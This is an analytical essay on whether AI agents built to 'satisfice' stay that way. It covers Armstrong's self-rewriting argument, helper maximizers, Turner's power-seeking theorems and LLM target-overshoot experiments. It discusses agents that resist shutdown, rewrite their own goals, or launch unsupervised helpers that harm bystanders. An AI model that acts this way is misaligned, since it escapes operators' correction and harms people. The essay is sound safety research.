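Many goods are nearly, but not completely, satiable. Simon's memorandum suggests that a flat pay-off, which treats all satisfactory results alike, may be a good approximation when value rises steeply at first and then levels off. Suppose x units of a resource are worth 100 × x / (x + 5), so that 20 units are worth 80. Someone who stops at 20 units loses about 3 in value if 25 were available, about 15 if 100 were, and about 19.5 if 1,000 were. The loss stays below 20 however large the supply becomes. If all goods behaved like this, a fixed threshold would allow only a limited amount of harm, although destroying nearly a fifth of all possible value for no reason would still be a serious harm.

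The benefit one person gets from more food, warmth or money for comfort plausibly levels off in this way, which helps explain why Slote's examples are so persuasive. But the benefit of saving more people does not, because the thousandth person Achilles could lift out of poverty would gain as much as the first. His task would therefore end only when nobody is left in poverty.

A designer cannot make a good satiable by refusing to count more of it. On the floodgate engineer's capped scale, the bystander's death counted for almost nothing once 960 others survived. But he lost his whole life, which was worth as much to him as each survivor's life was to that survivor.

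## Whether an artificial agent built to stop at enough stays that way

An artificial agent that can rewrite its own program could delete its threshold, and people would then lose whatever protection the threshold gave them. In the transplant case, a machine with a threshold of one survivor may refuse to kill the bystander. If it rewrote itself to maximize the number of survivors, it would have to kill him.

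### Armstrong's shortcut

Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that this change is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its target. Let U be the quantity the agent cares about, such as the number of paperclips. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. The expected amount of U is therefore at least as high with a maximizer at work as with an otherwise identical satisficer:

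E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists).

Suppose the satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would reach its target. It could carry out the strategy itself, but it might be easier to rewrite itself as a maximizer and let the maximizer reach the target. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless designers write exceptionally good rules against this kind of self-rewriting.

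He allowed one exception to the inequality: when other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. A commenter suggested that a satisficer might also avoid trying to take over the world because people would resist and might defeat it. But a competent maximizer would also account for that resistance, so it gives the satisficer no special reason to remain a satisficer.

The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer never lowers expected U, but this doesn't establish that a satisficer would become one, because a satisficer doesn't choose by the highest U. If staying a satisficer and becoming a maximizer both reach the target, the rule allows either. Armstrong's conclusion therefore also depends on how the agent picks among good enough options. An agent that takes the easiest one will rewrite itself if that is easiest, but an agent that first checks whether its current plan is good enough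 may never consider rewriting itself.

### The game show

A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has to change. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she turns those down.

Sally knows that she would accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet her target. As a satisficer she can therefore expect

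½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is too few. A maximizer would turn down the first offer and take the second, so as a maximizer she can expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

She rewrites herself before the show begins because only that change meets her target. Picking between the two prizes at random would fall short, with an expected value of 8.75.

Sally has trouble because she applies the same target to each choice separately. Another commenter pointed out that she could instead choose a strategy for the whole show. "Turn down the first prize if I win the toss" gives her an expected 9 paperclips, and she can follow it without wanting as many as possible. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer who plans ahead would already behave like a maximizer in many situations.

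A further reply in the discussion shows why that is too strong. When several strategies reach the target, a satisficer who plans ahead can still choose among them in her usual way. Suppose the host would offer 1,000 paperclips to anyone who turned down the 10. A maximizer would turn down the 10 to get the 1,000, but Sally could take the 10, because doing so already gives her strategy an expected value of 9. She needs a higher standard for the second stage of the show, not a different kind of goal.

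The original example still matters for an agent that can't commit itself to a plan. If the agent expects its later self to settle too early, it has a reason to change that later self, and one simple change is to make it a maximizer.

### Where the threshold sits

Several readers objected that Armstrong's result depends on how he described the agent. His satisficer has a utility function that always rises with more paperclips, plus a separate rule for when to stop. One commenter compared it to a man who wants as much money as possible and can switch off the laws whenever he likes, so he obeys them only until he notices that he can switch them off.

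The commenter proposed putting the threshold inside the utility function. If utility rises with the expected number of paperclips up to 9 and then stays flat, an agent that can already reach 9 gains nothing by becoming a paperclip maximizer. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximizer, though of a bounded quantity. He and the commenter agreed that the rest of their dispute was about words. The bounded version may be no safer for a potential victim. The engineer at the floodgate had a capped goal, and it required her to drown a bystander for a slightly better chance of reaching the cap.

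Another objection was that an agent already above its target has no reason to change. Armstrong agreed that a satisficer would be content to stay one if that meant it would always meet its target, but he thought it would then never get anything done. He added that a satisficer has no motive to *continue* meeting its target. An action is good enough once it raises the expected value to the required level, even if the agent expects to fall short later.

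A designer might therefore require the agent never to let its expected value fall below the target again. Armstrong thought such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because its expected value could never fall if it received no more information.

The discussion also covered agents with more than one target. Becoming a maximizer of one thing could ruin an agent's chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong replied that two targets reduce to one. If the agent wants at least N₁ of U₁ and N₂ of U₂, it can aim to keep the smaller of the two margins above zero:

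U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂).

It could then become a maximizer of U₃. This would be less dangerous for the bystander if U₂ measured his welfare, because gains to other people can't raise the smaller margin when that margin is his. But the formula protects only people whose welfare the designer has listed. A commenter hoped that an agent with hundreds of targets would find it hard to neglect anything important left off the list, since most things people care about are connected. Nobody in the discussion showed that this would work.

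Armstrong returned to the definition of a satisficer on LessWrong, the forum where he published the argument, in at least three more posts in March 2015, including "Defining a limited satisficer" and "Creating a satisficer". His 2017 post "Agents that don't become maximisers" discussed agents whose target has an upper limit as well as a lower one. A commenter on his original post had proposed such an agent, whose utility is 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. If a maximizer would make 1,000 paperclips, this agent has a reason not to become one, because it would then make too many.

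An agent can satisfy an upper limit on the *expected* number of paperclips and still risk the outcome the limit was meant to prevent. Suppose the agent arranges a 1 percent chance of becoming a maximizer that makes 1,000 paperclips, and otherwise makes none. The expected number is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is between 8 and 11, so the agent has met its target.

### Helpers that carry on

An agent can keep its own threshold and still build a maximizer. A commenter on Armstrong's post considered this the more realistic danger. Building a helper that gathers as much of something as it can is often a simple and effective way to get enough of it. The helper may then carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has enough.

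Suppose a hospital asks a machine to arrange treatment for 1,000 patients, and the machine hands the job to a scheduling program that maximizes the number treated. After ten days the program reaches 1,000, which meets the machine's goal, so the machine stops monitoring it. But the program keeps running, and it treats the bystander in the transplant surgeon case as a source of organs, even though the machine never chose to harm anyone.

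The helper need not be a maximizer. Another commenter mentioned a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself, which could do enormous damage without comparing any options. So forbidding satisficers to build maximizers would not be enough. Armstrong thought that a ban on becoming or releasing "a maximiser or something similar" would be very tricky to program.

An upper limit helps here if the agent counts everything the helper it builds will ever do. If the target is 1,000 patients, a scheduler that goes on to treat 50,000 would overshoot it, so the agent would have to build one that stops. But if the agent counts only the first ten days, or only patients in its own hospital, the limit doesn't cover the rest of the helper's work.

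### Why satisficers may still seek power

Armstrong's argument concerns agents that stop being satisficers. The American AI researcher Alexander Turner argued in November 2021 that even an agent that remains a satisficer will tend to seek power. He used "power" to mean the ability to bring about many different outcomes. A switched-off agent can't bring about anything further, so staying on is a simple form of power.

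Turner defined a satisficer as an agent that picks with equal probability among all the outcomes that reach its threshold. Suppose a machine can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. The outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, but we don't know which is worth which, so there are six ways to assign the values. A maximizer accepts being switched off in the two cases where that outcome is worth 10.

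On average, a random satisficer is no more likely than a maximizer to accept being switched off. If its threshold is 5, being switched off is good enough in four of the six cases. In each of those four, one other outcome is also good enough, so it accepts half the time. Its average chance of accepting is therefore 4/6 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as the maximizer's. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes instead of two, the chance would fall to 1 in 100.

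Turner and Tadepalli developed the general result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The result depends on whether changing a setting, such as the agent's goal, can redirect the agent's choice from one outcome to another. In one of their examples, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule does no optimizing, yet it chooses B under five of its six settings. The result doesn't cover a "stubborn" rule that chooses A whatever the setting.

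How a satisficer picks among good enough outcomes therefore matters a lot. Suppose the machine always considers being switched off first and accepts if that is good enough. The table gives its average chance of accepting over the six assignments.

| How the machine chooses | Threshold 10 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random among good enough outcomes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Accepts being switched off whenever that is good enough | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

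Lowering the threshold makes no difference under random choice, but under the second rule it makes the machine easier to switch off. Simon's satisficer takes the first good enough option it finds, so a designer could give it the same tendency by putting the harmless options first. The safety would come from that order, and the threshold would only let the harmless options count as good enough.

The result makes other assumptions that may fail in practice. It counts every reassignment of values to outcomes equally, but designers don't choose goals by shuffling values. It requires the larger set of outcomes to contain something like several copies of the smaller one. It also assumes that the agent knows how to reach the outcome it picks. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a character that picks a final outcome at random and steers towards it usually has to survive the first level, whereas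 one that only moves at random soon gets eaten.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines several theorems of this kind, including Turner and Tadepalli's. He argues that they don't establish that artificial agents with a wide variety of goals will seek enough power to disempower humanity, which is the claim needed to predict a catastrophe. Preferring to stay switched on in a small model is much less than seeking that much power. Even so, the table's first row undermines the assumption that asking an agent for less will by itself make it less inclined to resist its operators.

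### Aiming at a target instead of above it

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project that tries to design agents without any maximizing. A satisficer accepts any amount at or above a minimum. Heitzig's agents instead have an "aspiration", which in the simplest case is a single number that the expected total should equal. If the aspiration is 12 crates of food, an agent that expects to deliver 40 has failed.

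The agent first calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve from each situation. Any target within that range is feasible. It then has to divide the target among future situations so that their average matches the target.

Suppose the agent can send a truck down a road that has a 50 percent chance of being open. The truck can deliver anything from 0 to 40 crates if the road is open, and none if it is closed. The expected total can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 20, and the target of 12 is 60 percent of the way up that range. Once the agent learns whether the road is open, it sets its new target 60 percent of the way up the new range. That is 24 crates if the road is open and 0 if it is closed, so the average is still 12.

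Sometimes no single action can meet the agent's target. If the target were an average of 12 crates, and the only vehicles were a van that could deliver up to 8 and a ship that had to carry at least 16, the agent would choose between them at random. Aiming for 8 crates with the van and 16 with the ship, with a probability of one half for each, gives an average of 12.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues extended the method to several quantities at once in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). The designer specifies a region of acceptable results instead of a number, and the agent never adds the quantities up into one score. In one of their examples, an agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. After each step, the agent shifts the region, and shrinks it if necessary, so that it fits within what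 is still achievable.

Dima and colleagues proved that the expected totals will end up in the acceptable region if the region is feasible to begin with, the agent's model of the world is correct, and there are finitely many situations, none of which can recur. The amount of calculation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. For d quantities, the method needs d + 1 reference strategies to mark out what is achievable. The researchers could not prove how long it takes to find these strategies, but in tests on small, randomly generated problems, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to d.

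Their agents can also start as ordinary satisficers, with a region that extends up to the best achievable result. As the region shifts and shrinks, its upper end may drop below the best result still possible, so the agent avoids maximizing in some situations where a satisficer would not.

The guarantee covers only the average, though, and the truck in the example delivers either 24 crates or none. Heitzig's project illustrates how bad this could be with an agent that has to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could meet its target by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The target also leaves it free to choose moderate actions, and it is safer only if it does so.

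Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for making that choice. The agent could prefer actions that keep the total from varying much, that resemble what people usually do, or that avoid giving it the ability to make the world very unpredictable. Turner's result might not apply to an agent that uses either of the last two criteria. The result covers any rule that depends only on expected utility, even one that picks plans whose expected utility equals a set target. A criterion based on what people usually do depends on more than expected utility.

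These criteria can fail in surprising ways. In another example from Heitzig's project, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. Under one simple measure of moderation, the agent tries to keep its remaining target near the middle of what is still achievable, so it harvests six apples on each of the first two days. Under a second measure, it tries to keep each day's harvest moderate, but it does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth, and then has to take six on each of the last two. With both measures, the agent looks only one step ahead. Partly for such reasons, Dima and colleagues advise against strictly optimizing any safety criterion. They suggest having the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely, much as a quantilizer does.

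### What a target does for the bystander

In the floodgate case, drowning a bystander raises the chance of success from 98 to 99 percent. Under this approach, an engineer with a target of 98 percent can meet it by leaving him alone. But she would also meet it, on average, by sacrificing him with a probability of 98/99 and otherwise leaving the gate open. If the target is 98.5 percent, she has to sacrifice him at least half the time. An exact target prevents her from overshooting, but it includes no condition about the bystander.

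Dima and colleagues' version can take the bystander into account because it allows aspirations for several quantities. These can set a minimum probability for each desirable event and a maximum for each undesirable one. A designer could require at least a 98 percent chance of success and at most a 0.1 percent chance that the engineer kills anyone. The engineer meets both requirements by leaving the bystander alone, but not by sacrificing him half the time. Because the required chance of success is fixed below 100 percent, the engineer also has no duty to keep making success more certain.

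If the designer demanded a 98.5 percent chance of success and kept the limit on killing, no strategy would satisfy both, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Somebody would have to decide which requirement to relax. The limit on killing acts much like a side constraint, and the designer has to think of it and write it down.

The approach remains unproven outside small, fully known problems. Heitzig's group began with agents that learned from experience but had difficulties with the learning methods and switched to planning with a known model. Dima and colleagues report only preliminary signs that learning works for a single quantity. The group has also set aside, for now, the separate problem of preventing an agent from getting other agents to maximize on its behalf. The project assumes that programmers write the decision rule by hand and that training can't change it. That would block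 Armstrong's shortcut, but it excludes agents that consist of a single large neural network, such as language models.

### Do language models keep to a target?

An agent built on a language model has no separate component that tells it when to stop, so its designers rely on training and written instructions. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how well this works by giving two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple tasks in which more is not always better. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta had asked in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* whether the old worry about runaway maximizers still applied to language models, and the project grew out of that question.

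Each run lasted 100 steps, and each model did ten runs of every task. At each step the model saw the current numbers, its separate rewards and the full history of the run, and it replied with one or two whole numbers. There were four tasks:

- **One level to keep steady.** The model had to hold a quantity near its target while random changes pushed it up and down, as a body does with its temperature.
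- **Two levels to keep steady.** The same, with two independent quantities.
- **Two totals to build up in balance.** The model could add up to ten units per step, and each further unit on the same side earned less.
- **A renewable resource.** The model had to harvest food without taking so much that it grew back slowly.

With a single level, both models mostly kept it close to the target and readily did nothing when it was too high. With two levels, both often behaved sensibly for a while and then pushed one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels under control for about 40 steps, then began to raise the second, which finished 227 units above its target when the allowed deviation was 10.

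The most extreme run was also by GPT-4o mini. It raised one level by 5 more units almost every time it acted, and ended nearly 11,000 units above the target. The instructions didn't reward this. Under the scoring formula, the model's 99th step gained 325 points for consumption and lost almost 110,000 for overshooting. A model trying to maximize its score would have stopped much earlier, so "maximizer" describes this model's behaviour better than its goal.

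The balancing task gave a similar result. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first total at every step from the 11th to the 100th, and finished with 1,076 in the first total and 154 in the second. The last ten units added about 0.9 points to its score, but would have added about 6.3 if put into the second total. The imbalance also reduced its score by 460 points at that step. Instructions that mentioned the need for balance improved performance but did not eliminate the failures. With the renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too much, while GPT-4o mini harvested too little and often fell into repetitive cycles.

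Pihlakas and Kuriakose read through the logs, labelled the patterns they found and published selected examples with the raw data. They did not calculate how often each failure occurred, though some runs went well from beginning to end. The study therefore shows that these failures happen and what they look like, but gives no failure rates to compare with those of other agents.

The study also covers only two small models from 2024, since replaced by far more capable ones. Newer models may well handle these tasks, or may fail only over much longer periods. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't claim to know the cause of the failures. One of their hypotheses is that a model increasingly copies its own recent answers instead of following its instructions, so that a few rising numbers lead to more. Another is that training has taught models to treat "more" as better when they are unsure. These causes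 would need different remedies, because shortening the history might stop a model from copying itself but would do little about a general preference for more.

Unlike Armstrong's satisficer, both models drifted away from their targets without deciding to abandon them or rewriting their own programs. Drift is a more ordinary risk for anyone relying on a threshold, because it requires neither a plan nor the ability to self-modify.

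### From overshooting to harming people

Exceeding a target is not the same as sacrificing people. GPT-4o mini's runaway level was a number in a text exchange, and nobody would have been worse off had it reached a million. An agent can also harm people without exceeding its target at all. Suppose a warehouse asks an agent to get 100 orders packed each day:

| What the staff can pack safely | The agent stops at 100 | The agent goes on to 130 |
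|---|---|---|
| 80 orders | Staff get hurt | More staff get hurt |
| 100 orders | Nobody gets hurt | Staff get hurt |
| 150 orders | Nobody gets hurt | Nobody gets hurt |

Stopping at the target matters only in the middle row. In the first row the target is too high, and in the last row the agent merely packs more than anyone asked for.

These experiments bear on the moral question only if the numbers represent how someone is faring. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the level in their task could stand for a signal from another body, such as a human's. If it were a patient's blood sugar, the runaway dosing would kill the patient. Nobody else would gain from this, so it would be gratuitous harm rather than a sacrifice. The balancing task comes closer to a sacrifice. If the two totals were the welfare of two people, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have stopped helping one of them and given everything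 to the other, who by then hardly benefited. But the neglected person would only have missed out on further help, not lost anything they already had.

To test whether an agent built to satisfice would sacrifice people, researchers would have to give it a way to get more of what it seeks by seriously harming someone, make that harm clear to it, and include a harmless option that meets its target. They could then vary the target and see whether the agent harms people more often when the target is high, and whether it goes on harming them after reaching the target. If the harm continued at the same rate whatever the target, the cause would have to be something other than a failure to stop.

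*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) uses part of this design. Its benchmark, EconSafeBench, gives language-model agents an economic objective and the tools to pursue it, such as the ability to place trades, set wages or use customers' data. It then checks whether they break rules on regulation, information, fairness and the use of data. A hiring agent that sets an unfairly low wage to save its employer money makes an identifiable person worse off for someone else's benefit, unlike an agent that merely overshoots a numerical target. However, an agent could pass by keeping to the rules while still maximizing everything else.
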